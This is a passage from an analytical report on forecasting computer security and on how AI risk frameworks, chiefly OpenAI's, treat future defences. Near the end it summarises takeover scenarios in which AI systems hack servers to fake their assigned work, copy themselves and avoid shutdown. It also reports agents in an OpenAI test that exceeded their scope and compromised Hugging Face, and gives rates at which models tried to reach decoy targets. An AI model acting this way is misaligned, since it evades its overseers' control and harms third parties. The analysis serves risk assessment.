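The evidence from 2026 is compatible with several of these positions, but they lead to different expectations for the next few years.

| Position | Observations that would support it |
|---|---|
| Attackers gain first and defenders later | Attackers' use of zero-days rises, then falls as repeated searches of the same programs find fewer flaws |
| Defenders gain only with wide coverage | Losses fall where suppliers install fixes automatically, and stay high where each owner has to act |
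| Trailing organisations lose their protection | Gangs attack many victims that used to be too small to be profitable, while large firms' risk holds steady or falls |
| Nobody can yet tell | Results of model tests and counts of flaws repeatedly fail to predict losses a year or two later |

Incidents at small firms were already becoming more common before 2025, so a further rise at the same pace would be weak evidence of any effect from AI. A faster rise, especially among firms with little money to steal, would support Murphy and Stone's argument.

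AI could also make the long-term gain easier to test. Researchers can now run the same saved model on each new release with the same budget, which holds search effort constant. The older studies of ageing code could not do this. If the model finds 100 flaws in one release of a hospital's records program and 20 in a release three years later, the later release probably has fewer flaws of the kinds that model can find. A newer model should also search the later release, because attackers will have newer models too.

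## Methods for forecasting future security and their record

Several groups of specialists publish security forecasts for specific dates. Some of those dates have passed, so an assessor can compare the forecasts with what happened. The most formal forecasts come from cryptography, where a hospital, for example, has to decide today how to encrypt records that must stay secret for decades.

### Choosing key lengths decades ahead

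RSA is a widely used encryption system whose public key contains the product of two large, secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor that product into the two primes can work out the private key and read the messages. Longer keys are harder to factor but slower to use, so designers want the shortest key that is still secure.

Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, proposed a way to choose the length for any year up to 2050. They started from DES, the US encryption standard of 1977. Finding a DES key by trial takes about 500,000 Mips years, where one Mips year is the work that a VAX minicomputer of the 1970s does in a year. They assumed that this was enough to protect businesses until 1982, and asked how much work would be equally out of reach later. Their default assumptions were:

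- Computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months.
- Attackers' budgets double every ten years.
- Better mathematical methods halve the work of factoring every 18 months.

The first two give the amount of work that is out of reach in year *y*:

W(y) = 500,000 × 2^((y−1982)/1.5) × 2^((y−1982)/10) Mips years

W grows about 200-fold per decade. To convert it into a key length, Lenstra and Verheul started from a 512-bit key that researchers had factored in 1999 with less than 10,000 Mips years of work. They estimated how the work grows with key length using the formula for the number field sieve, the fastest known factoring method. They then chose the shortest key that would still take at least W to factor after allowing for mathematical progress since 1999. This gives 1,369 bits for 2010, 1,881 for 2020, 2,236 for 2026 and 2,493 for 2030.

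As a check, they replaced the 1999 case with factorings from 1988 and 1994, and the recommended lengths barely changed. Official advice is in the same range. Giry (2020), in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, reports that NIST, the US standards agency, recommends at least 2,048 bits up to 2030, and that Germany's cybersecurity agency recommends at least 3,000 bits.

### Factoring records since 1999

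The table compares the recommended lengths with the largest RSA challenge numbers publicly factored. The last column uses Lenstra and Verheul's formula to show what the record would have been if computing power, budgets and mathematics had all improved at their default rates since 1999.

| Year | Public record | Recommended minimum | Record at the default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 663 bits | 1,149 bits | about 680 bits |
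| 2009 | 768 bits | 1,323 bits | about 810 bits |
| 2020 | 829 bits | 1,881 bits | about 1,230 bits |
| 2026 | 896 bits | 2,236 bits | about 1,510 bits |

The method's advice has worked, since nobody has publicly factored a key close to the recommended length. Its forecasts of progress did well for ten years but then far exceeded the actual records. The announcement of the 768-bit record, which ScienceBlog reprinted as *New record in the area of prime number decomposition*, made a similar mistake by predicting that 1,024-bit keys would become about as vulnerable within a decade. By late 2026, nobody had publicly factored one.

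Low spending is at least part of the reason the records have fallen behind, though computers or mathematics may also have improved more slowly than expected. Lenstra and Verheul's method allows for an attacker with at least $841 million of hardware in 2026. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, broke the 2020 record in September 2026 by factoring RSA-260, an 862-bit number, and put the cost at about $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026).

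Lu used the number field sieve, and AI coding agents helped him adapt existing software to graphics processors. A member of the team that set the 2020 record told Scientific American (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*) that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computing as the team's number. But Lu made the longest step about ten times cheaper than the best published work. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, also found that their 795-bit record took significantly less computing than earlier records had suggested.

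Public records are therefore a poor guide to what a rich attacker can do. By the formula for the number field sieve, factoring a 1,024-bit key takes about 78 times as much work as factoring RSA-260, so it would cost roughly $32 million at Lu's prices. Many governments could afford that, though the estimate ignores the difficulty of running so large a calculation. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, November 2026) reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had found cheaper ways to factor such keys and to forge signatures made with them.

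Keys of 2,048 bits, the usual minimum today, are much safer against this kind of attack. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, estimates that factoring one would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit record. The record would reach 2,048 bits in about 24 years at Lenstra and Verheul's default rates, or in more than 50 years at its average pace since 1999.

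These estimates hold only if attackers have to factor the key, as Lenstra and Verheul explicitly assumed. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes an attack from 2026 that avoids factoring. For a 2,048-bit key, it cuts the work from 2^112 operations to 2^90, a factor of about four million. But it works only on a basic form of RSA that some security hardware and online services use, and the attacker must first have billions of chosen numbers processed by the device that holds the key. The paper on the attack had not yet been peer reviewed.

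Even a perfect forecast of the key lengths needed would help little in assessing a hospital's security. Lenstra and Verheul wrote that nearly all the failures they had seen came from badly designed systems or weak passwords, not short keys. In one of their examples, a network split each 14-character password into two halves and encrypted them separately. An attacker could then guess each half separately, which, for passwords made of letters and digits, cuts the maximum number of guesses from about 10^25 to about 7 × 10^12.

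### Quantum computers and Mosca's inequality

Lenstra and Verheul left out quantum computers because in 2001 it was unclear whether anyone could build a useful one. A large enough quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm, a factoring method from 1994. Doubling a key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the work of the number field sieve by about a billion, but multiplies the work of Shor's algorithm by only about eight. Longer keys would therefore hardly help, and owners would have to replace RSA altogether.

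The cryptographer Michele Mosca gave a simple test of whether they are starting early enough. They are too late if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the owner needs to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until somebody has a quantum computer that can break it. The secrecy period counts because a spy can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later.

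Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 25 years (x), the hospital needs 5 years from 2026 to change its systems (y), and a code-breaking machine arrives 14 years after 2026, in 2040 (z). Then x + y is 30, so the hospital is 16 years too late. Records that it sends in 2031, just before it finishes the change, should stay secret until 2056, but anyone who copied them can read them from 2040. Even an instant change would not protect records that a spy has already copied. The hospital's login system is at less risk because a login needs protection only while it takes place. Its x is near zero, so the 5-year change would finish well before the machine arrives.

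The inequality doesn't give a value for z, and there is no series of records from which to estimate it. *Is RSA broken?* gives 21 as the largest number factored with Shor's algorithm, and Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, writes that quantum computers can't yet factor even 21 without cheating. Estimates of the machine required have also changed a great deal. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million.

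Mosca estimated in 2015 that there was a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would break a major public-key system by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. None is known to have done so. His figures made this the more likely outcome, so it is only weak evidence for or against them.

Governments have set deadlines for replacing vulnerable encryption without knowing when a quantum computer will be able to break it. NIST plans to deprecate 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. In 2025 Britain's NCSC told organisations to plan their move to quantum-resistant encryption by 2028, finish the most urgent parts by 2031 and complete it by 2035. A hospital that finishes in 2035 and must keep its records secret for 25 years is safe only if nobody builds a code-breaking quantum computer before 2060.

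Events at the end of 2026 cast doubt on these dates. In late November, Germany's cybersecurity agency investigated rumours that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA, although no company had claimed to have done so, according to Hindustan Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026). On 2 December, US agencies and large technology companies urged everyone to move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, on the blog thezvi, attributes these warnings to unpublished results at OpenAI and Anthropic.

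The next day Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common system based on elliptic curves, which use different mathematics from RSA. By default, Lenstra and Verheul had assumed no mathematical progress against such systems and recommended 170 bits for 2026, or 205 for cautious users, both below the 256 bits of P-256. While the new results are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the assumption of no progress has failed.

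The replacements depend on similar assumptions. Anthropic had just published a quantum algorithm that would solve some of the mathematical problems behind two of the new standards faster than earlier methods. The speedup applies only to keys much longer than anyone uses, so it currently has no practical effect.

### Forecasts of vulnerability counts

Vulnerability discovery models predict how many flaws people will report in a program. Researchers fit a curve to the reports so far and extend it. Two common shapes are:

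- Linear: F(t) = a + bt
- Logistic: F(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t−m)))

F(t) is the total reported by time t. In the linear model, it rises by b each month without limit. The logistic curve is S-shaped. Reports are rare at first, come fastest at time m, and slow down as the total approaches K. The constant r sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose people report ten flaws a month in a new browser version during its first year. A linear model predicts another 120 in the second year, while a logistic model with a limit of 150 flaws in total predicts at most 30 more.

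In *Empirical Methods for Evaluating Vulnerability Models*, Nguyen (2014) tested how well such models fitted past vulnerability reports and predicted later ones for many versions of Chrome, Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari. The simple linear model predicted best for the first twelve months after a version's release, and logistic models did better after that. Nguyen also found that the US government's vulnerability database attributed many flaws to old versions that did not contain them, which may have distorted earlier tests.

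FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, forecasts the total number of CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) for all software. Its February 2026 forecast for the year had a median of 59,427 and a 90 per cent interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). The total for 2025 was just over 49,100 (Quinn, *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers*, 2026).

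Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counted 20,293 new CVE entries by the end of April and called FIRST's February forecast 46 per cent too low. But he compared the count with monthly predictions that add up to 43,757 for the year. The count was only about 2 per cent above 19,809, a third of FIRST's median forecast for the year. Gamblin's new forecast for the year was 65,632, and FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000 in June, according to Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*.

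Both revisions were soon out of date. Gamblin's model predicted 5,499 entries for August, but Help Net Security reported 10,740. The two sources count slightly differently, but not by enough to explain the gap. If the monthly number rose steadily from April to August and then stays at the August level, the total for 2026 will be about 99,000. That would be about 50% more than FIRST's June forecast, but still within its February interval.

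The interval may therefore prove correct, but its upper end is nearly four times its lower end. FIRST's median forecast for 2027 was 51,018 (ITPro, *CVEs are set to top 50,000 this year, marking a record high*, 2026), which is 14 per cent below its median for 2026 and now looks much too low.

Even an accurate count of catalogued flaws would not measure security. More than half of the growth Gamblin found between early 2025 and early 2026 came from GitHub, which was adding flaws it had already listed elsewhere. Under 1 per cent of the entries he expected from GitHub and the security company VulnCheck for the rest of the year would need prompt attention, either because attackers were already using the flaw or because a scoring system gave them more than a 10 per cent chance of doing so. The count also leaves out how quickly users install fixes.

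### Expert judgement

Experts can consider factors that formulas leave out, but their forecasts are often too vague to check. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) reviewed research and real attacks, and graded AI's effect on each stage of attack and defence from "no demonstrated effect" to large-scale use. They argued that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, and that defenders could gain the advantage later with a coordinated effort. This forecast gives no date or measure of advantage, so almost anything that happens in the next few years would fit it.

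Their paper also shows how quickly such reviews go out of date. It excluded attacks on cryptography on the grounds that they were beyond AI's abilities at the time, while noting that AI might help with them later. Within two years, AI agents had made 1,024-bit RSA keys cheaper to attack.

Other predictions have proved too optimistic about defence. The Ware Report predicted in 1970 that security would improve substantially if research went well, but specialists were still complaining of the same basic problems decades later. The designers of AISI's Zero Energy test expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, but two did. Karger and Schell's prediction of either a disaster or effective security within thirty years can't be scored until 2032.

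*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is unusual because it predicts a level of defence. It uses a scale, developed by the research organisation RAND, that rates an AI company by the strongest attackers it can keep out, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5. In the scenario, the leading AI company is at level 2 in early 2026 and working towards level 3, which would stop top criminal groups, and China steals one of its models in early 2027. These predictions have dates and use a fixed scale, but outsiders can't easily check them, because companies don't publish their weaknesses and a victim may not notice a theft. They also cover only a few rich companies that spies target, so they can't be used to forecast security at hospitals.

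Forecasting panels, which ask many people for probabilities, make accuracy easier to measure. The usual measure is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance that most regional hospitals will install urgent fixes within a week by 2030 scores 0.09 if they do and 0.49 if they don't. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25, so a panel is useful only if its average over many questions is below that. There seems to be no published score for a panel's forecasts of how well ordinary organisations will defend themselves.

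### Adoption curves and AI trends

An assessor can also extrapolate from how fast organisations are adopting a protection. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, like the logistic one for vulnerability reports, but the early part of the curve gives little indication of where adoption will level off.

Suppose 1 per cent of hospitals had some new protection in 2024, 2 per cent in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026. A curve that levels off at 100 per cent fits these figures and predicts about 41 per cent for 2030, but a curve that levels off at 20 per cent fits almost equally well and predicts about 17 per cent. Web encryption followed the first kind of curve, while signed domain names followed the second in most countries. The difference came from who paid and who benefited, which the early figures could not show.

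Measures of how well organisations maintain their systems can also change direction. A straight line through the Qualys patching figures for 2022 to 2024 predicts that about 18 per cent of cases would still be open after four weeks in 2025, but the actual figure was 35 per cent.

Forecasters can similarly extrapolate attackers' capabilities from AI trends, but small differences in the estimated growth rate lead to very different forecasts after several years. AISI made two estimates, three months apart, of how fast the length of cyber task that AI models can complete is growing. Over four years, the slower rate gives 64-fold growth and the faster rate gives nearly 1,200-fold growth. Neither estimate is enough to predict how many attacks will succeed, because that also depends on the defences.

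### Where no forecast exists

| Method | Useful horizon | What it forecasts | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key lengths | 20 to 30 years, without quantum computers | Attack: the work needed to break a key | Recommended RSA keys still safe from factoring; progress overestimated after 2009 |
| Mosca's inequality | As long as the data must stay secret | Whether defenders will replace encryption in time | Untested; needs a separate forecast of z |
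| Vulnerability discovery models | About a year for the linear model | Reports of flaws in one program | Best model changes with the program's age |
| FIRST's forecasts | Less than a year for the median | Published flaws in all software | Medians soon out of date; very wide interval likely to hold |
| Expert judgement | Varies | Both attack and defence | Some too optimistic about defence; many too vague to score |
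| Adoption curves | A few years, once adoption is well under way | Defence: the spread of one protection | Early figures don't show the final level |
| AI trends | Months to a year or two | Attack: what models can do in tests | Doubling time revised sharply within three months |

Forecasts of cryptographic key lengths look furthest ahead and have the best record, so the length of the horizon does not explain why some forecasts are better than others. Cryptographers have advantages that other forecasters lack: the problem stays the same from year to year, they can measure how much computation the best published attack needs, and they can add a safety margin by recommending a longer key than they expect to need. An assessor has no equally simple way to add a margin to a hospital's defences.

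None of these methods forecasts how well defended ordinary organisations will be. Adoption curves come closest, but each covers a single protection, and a hospital that has that protection may still be easy to break into another way. Most of the other methods forecast what attackers will be able to do or how many flaws people will publish.

A direct forecast would need data something like the factoring records, such as the results of running the same test attack on typical hospital networks every year. Even a few years of results would show how much the baseline usually changes from year to year. Without them, an assessor who gives a single figure for hospitals in 2030 is relying on her own judgement, and there are no past forecasts of the same kind to show how far off it is likely to be.

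## How AI risk assessments treat future security

Nobody publishes tested forecasts of how well ordinary organisations will defend themselves, but AI developers have to decide which models are too dangerous to release. They can assume that defences will stay the same, predict that they will change, or say nothing about it, and OpenAI has done each of these in its published documents.

### Dates in OpenAI's thresholds

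The largest AI developers publish frameworks that set out which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. A model that reaches the High level in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. The safeguards are meant to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

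Some of the thresholds compare a model with the tools or work of a particular year, but the cybersecurity ones don't.

| Threshold | What OpenAI compares the model with |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Tools available in 2021 |
| AI self-improvement, High | Researchers' "2024 baseline" |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | The pace of progress in 2024 |
| Cybersecurity, High | "Reasonably hardened targets", or "operationally relevant vulnerabilities"; no date |
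| Cybersecurity, Critical | "Hardened real-world critical systems", or "hardened targets"; no date |

The biological threshold uses 2021 as its baseline for attackers' tools, so the baseline doesn't change as AI improves. Without a fixed date, each new model would look less dangerous merely because earlier models already gave similar help. However, the threshold has no matching date for defences such as vaccines.

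OpenAI sets a High cyber threshold because a model that reaches it "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance". "Current" could mean April 2025, when OpenAI published the text, which would fix the baseline for comparison, or it could mean the date of each new assessment, so that the baseline changes every time. In the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic found this version's structure more sensible than the last but was still "moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber".

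### Whether a model could fall below the Critical threshold

A model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity, without human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how much protection makes a system "hardened".

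Suppose that in 2026 a model can break into 12 of 20 well-protected systems, and OpenAI rates it Critical. The makers of those systems then spend four years removing flaws, and in 2030 a saved copy of the model can break into only 2 of the current versions. If "hardened" means hardened by the standards of the day, the unchanged model has fallen below the threshold, but if OpenAI keeps testing it on the 2026 versions, it stays Critical however much security improves.

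Tests on current versions are more useful for estimating harm in 2030, but only for targets that run those versions. A hospital still using the 2026 versions would be as exposed as before, and the developer might have dropped the extra safeguards because leading organisations had improved.

The second condition could also lapse because an attack strategy is novel only until other people learn of it. A developer might argue that a model no longer meets the condition if it repeats a strategy it devised earlier. Accepting that argument would not make anyone safer, because old methods still work on targets that have not fixed the weakness.

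A model can also become more dangerous after its assessment. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better tools and methods for using it. A model that fell below the threshold as computer systems became more secure could therefore rise above it again without new training.

### How OpenAI applied the threshold to GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra would be the first model the company designated as Critical.

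Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. On this test, Astra succeeded much more often than Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days.

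Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it combined previously unknown flaws so that opening a single file let it escape the browser's protections and run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

OpenAI therefore seems to have judged Astra against the defences of 2026. The evidence it described in detail covers one browser and one operating system, which may not count as "many" systems, although a flaw in either could affect a huge number of machines. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra could find and exploit flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The testing company Irregular saw no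 successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. Both findings could be true if Irregular meant something stricter by "hardened" than Glaese meant by "well-protected", but the threshold does not define how strict "hardened" is.

The tests also slightly changed the software they used as targets. OpenAI was reporting the two V8 zero-days to the maintainers, so updated browsers should no longer have those flaws, though Astra might find others. Its rating is best read as describing what Astra could do against the software of 2026.

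If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still promised a revision. By then the company had paused some training for two weeks. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra Critical.

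OpenAI then judged Astra safe enough to release because of safeguards on the model itself. It limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities, added monitoring, and trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. In tests designed to trick the models into helping, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also wants defenders to use Astra to find flaws, but it did not make the release conditional on how many they fix.

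### Present and future security in OpenAI's other decisions

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explicitly justifies a ban on live internet access during frontier training by citing the "current state of alignment research, monitoring systems, and the security of internet infrastructure". OpenAI therefore bases the ban on present conditions and does not count on future improvement. It can reconsider the ban if the internet becomes more secure.

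By contrast, OpenAI wrote in its August announcement, "We expect models to soon drive most security work". It expects this to let its safeguards keep pace with more capable models. The forecast may well be right, but it gives no date, and break-ins could become more common even if models did most of the security work. The forecast also mainly concerns OpenAI's own defences, which are likely to improve much sooner than a hospital's.

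A third approach is to make a rule depend on future security without predicting it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and these limits could change "as confidence in safety, security, and alignment techniques increases". Somebody must still decide what evidence would justify more confidence. OpenAI suggests requiring developers to show they can monitor a model before they go beyond the first limit.

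### The EU code and other developers' frameworks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the systemic risks of the most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of how it follows the code. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks.

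The governance framework covers smaller disasters, with examples starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Its highest cyber tier nonetheless uses the same wording as the Critical threshold. A single attack on hospitals could kill more than 50 people without exploiting a hardened system, so the highest tier is a poor guide to that risk. The tier below fits better because it covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets".

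The document also says that when OpenAI accepts a model's risk, it records why, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". An assessor could use this record to state the level of defence she is assuming. For example, she might accept a model's risk on the condition that at least 80 per cent of regional hospitals install urgent fixes within two weeks. If a survey later found that only 60 per cent did, the developer would have to reconsider. Outsiders could then check the assumption if the developer published it.

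Other developers have set their cyber thresholds differently. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks and listed them as a capability to keep investigating, so it stated no baseline. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used two kinds of threshold. One was the ability to automate attacks on organisations with limited security. The other was a cut of at least 90 per cent in the cost or resources needed for a serious attack.

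Both kinds depend on the baseline. If weak organisations improve their security, a model may no longer be able to attack them automatically. A large cut in the cost of an attack can matter little if good defences keep the attack expensive. A cut from $10 million to $1 million leaves the attack out of reach for most criminals, whereas a cut from $10,000 to $1,000 could expose thousands of small clinics.

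### Marginal risk

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a method for judging the marginal risk of AI models whose developers release them openly. It makes the state of defence an explicit part of the assessment. An assessor would:

1. Identify the threat and who might carry it out.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
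5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The assessor records the current baseline in the third step and considers how it could change in the fifth. For a model that writes exploits for known flaws, the assessor would first describe how quickly hospitals install fixes now, then ask whether they could install them faster.

The weakness is that readers can easily take "could" to mean "will". Defending against WannaCry was technically easy, for example, but many computer owners had not installed the fix. The fifth step therefore works best if the assessor names the people who would have to act and gives a reason to think they would.

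Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies of misuse had often skipped some of these steps. A US Commerce Department agency then used the idea of marginal risk in its 2024 report on open-weight models. The agency recommended watching for evidence of danger rather than restricting such models immediately.

A common objection to marginal comparisons is that they can miss a large total increase in risk. If ten models come out in turn and each adds 7 per cent to the risk that existed just before its release, the risk nearly doubles, even though no single release looks alarming. Comparing every model with a fixed year, as OpenAI does with 2021 for biological weapons, avoids this problem.

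OpenAI's framework uses the term "marginal risk" more narrowly. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause covers increases in risk caused by competitors' models, but not changes in how well targets defend themselves.

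### Where the baseline enters a quantitative model

In 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues quantified these comparisons by modelling AI-assisted attacks. Human experts, and AI systems imitating experts, estimated how an AI model with given scores on two hacking tests would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. The researchers then combined the estimates in a simulation, so that the result reflected the uncertainty in them.

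This kind of risk model depends on the target's defences in two places. Estimators need the chance of success at each step without AI, and they have to judge how much an AI model with a certain test score would help against those defences.

An invented example shows how much defences can affect the risk that AI adds. Suppose an attack has five steps, and AI raises the chance of success at each step from 0.5 to 0.7. The chance of completing the attack rises from about 3 per cent to 17 per cent, an increase of 14 percentage points. Now suppose better defences lower the two figures to 0.3 and 0.5. AI still adds 0.2 at every step, but the chance of completing the attack rises only from 0.2 per cent to 3 per cent. The risk that AI adds has fallen by nearly 80 per cent, although the AI system is the same.

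Murray, Quarks and colleagues left out new defences, so their results apply to better AI used against unchanged targets. An assessor could run the same models with several baselines for 2030, which would at least show whether her decision depends on which baseline is right.

### Adaptation buffers

Some researchers think society should plan to improve baseline security before dangerous capabilities spread. The policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2025 that trying to keep such capabilities from most people permanently is the wrong strategy, because the cost of matching any given AI system falls quickly. She proposed strengthening defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

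Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how long defenders need:

time to find flaws + time to release fixes + time to install them < buffer

AISI's estimate that open models lag the best closed ones by four to six months implies a buffer of about 150 days. If a browser maker needs 30 days to search its code and 60 to release fixes, and users take 55 days to install them, the total is 145 days, just within the buffer. If the maker of a hospital scanner also needs 30 days to search its code but takes 120 to approve a fix, and the hospital takes another 90 to install it, the total is 240 days, and the scanner is exposed for about three months after the buffer ends.

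Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, made a similar case to a US congressional subcommittee in June. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. He wanted defenders to get advanced AI capabilities first so that they could find flaws, write and test fixes, and sort through security alerts. Like Murphy and Stone, he expected AI to make weak organisations worth attacking, and he gave small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government as examples.

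Meserole's testimony also gives a reason to expect shorter buffers. In what he calls adversarial distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. The new model picks up abilities from the stronger model but not its safeguards, and if the developer releases it openly, anyone can use it. The forum's members would benefit commercially from a crackdown on such copying, but the copying would shorten buffers whatever their motives.

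Defenders could gain time by starting work before an AI capability arrives. Meserole notes that in early 2025 researchers predicted the best score on a software engineering test would rise from roughly 60 per cent to 87 per cent by early 2026. The leading models then scored around 80 per cent, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93 per cent. He argues that the newest models' cyber abilities should therefore not have been a surprise. However, a hospital gains time from such a forecast only if somebody pays for its security work.

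The buffers also overlap. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task the best models can do doubles every 4.7 months, which is about as long as the buffer. By the time defenders have adapted to one generation of models, attackers may be about to get the next. Defenders therefore gain more from changes that close off a whole class of attack, such as moving to memory-safe languages, than from rushing to fix individual flaws.

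### Hacking in arguments about AI takeover

The longest-range forecasts that depend on computer security concern AI systems that might seize control from people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky considers whether AI systems could succeed at this if they worked together, leaving aside whether they would want to.

Karnofsky imagines that around 2036 a company trains an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do from a computer. He assumes that training it takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more copies.

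People might respond by switching off the servers, so the AI systems would need some that were safe from shutdown. The systems might exploit flaws in a company's servers to appear to be doing their assigned work. Later, they might infiltrate computers around the world and disable other people's equipment. But Karnofsky also describes methods that don't require hacking, such as recruiting human allies to rent servers for them.

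Hacking matters more in his second scenario, where people cautiously run only a few advanced systems. One system could then break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit a few people and start making money. He writes, "Given the current state of cybersecurity, that seems like a big concern."

In this sentence he assumes that computer security in a scenario set years later will be no better than in his own time. In a footnote he supports this with lists of serious breaches and of quotations about cybersecurity, and adds a webcomic as "not-exactly-rigorous" evidence. He gives no reason to expect the same weaknesses in 2036. Still, an AI system looking for somewhere to run could choose the worst-defended servers anywhere, so even a large improvement in average security might not stop it. The assumption is weaker if the system has to break out of one particular company's computers, because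 that company could prepare for it.

### How much risk would remain if security were solved

A discussion on an AI safety forum was about how much the danger from AI would fall if engineers removed nearly all vulnerabilities from important software and replaced most old systems, including the small computers inside other devices.

Several people argued that better security would make little difference, because a highly capable AI system could still trick or persuade people into giving it access, exploit an administrator's mistake, or find the few machines that nobody had upgraded. One experienced practitioner argued that skilled testers with enough time and no artificial restrictions still almost always get full control of an organisation's network. In his view, decades of progress had made break-ins harder but had not much changed whether a determined attacker gets in.

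The best counterargument is that early advanced systems may have uneven abilities. A system that writes excellent code but is poor at physical tasks would lose its main advantage if it could not hack. It would have to learn to act in the physical world, where experiments take time and people might notice them. Secure computers would also be useful whatever form AI takes, so engineers could start securing them before anyone knew the details.

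The disagreement is largely about whether hacking is one route among several or a step that every route requires. Suppose an AI system has three independent routes to power (hacking, persuasion and buying what it needs), each with a 50 per cent chance of working. Its chance of succeeding by at least one route is 87.5 per cent, and blocking hacking completely lowers that only to 75 per cent. But if the system has to hack its way out of a laboratory before it can try anything else, blocking hacking lowers its chance to zero.

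One participant therefore thought security would mostly provide extra time, in two situations. A company might pause a dangerous project, but thieves might steal the unfinished system and run it. A prototype might also escape from a test before its developers discovered that its goals were wrong.

Something like the second situation happened in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went beyond the test but did not take over anything larger. OpenAI later simulated similar conditions with decoy targets and without the usual safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

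OpenAI responded by cutting its training computers off from the internet and having teams of its strongest models keep trying to get out. This part of the takeover argument depends on how secure a few AI companies are, and they can improve their own systems without waiting for the rest of the world.

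## When planners should not rely on future security

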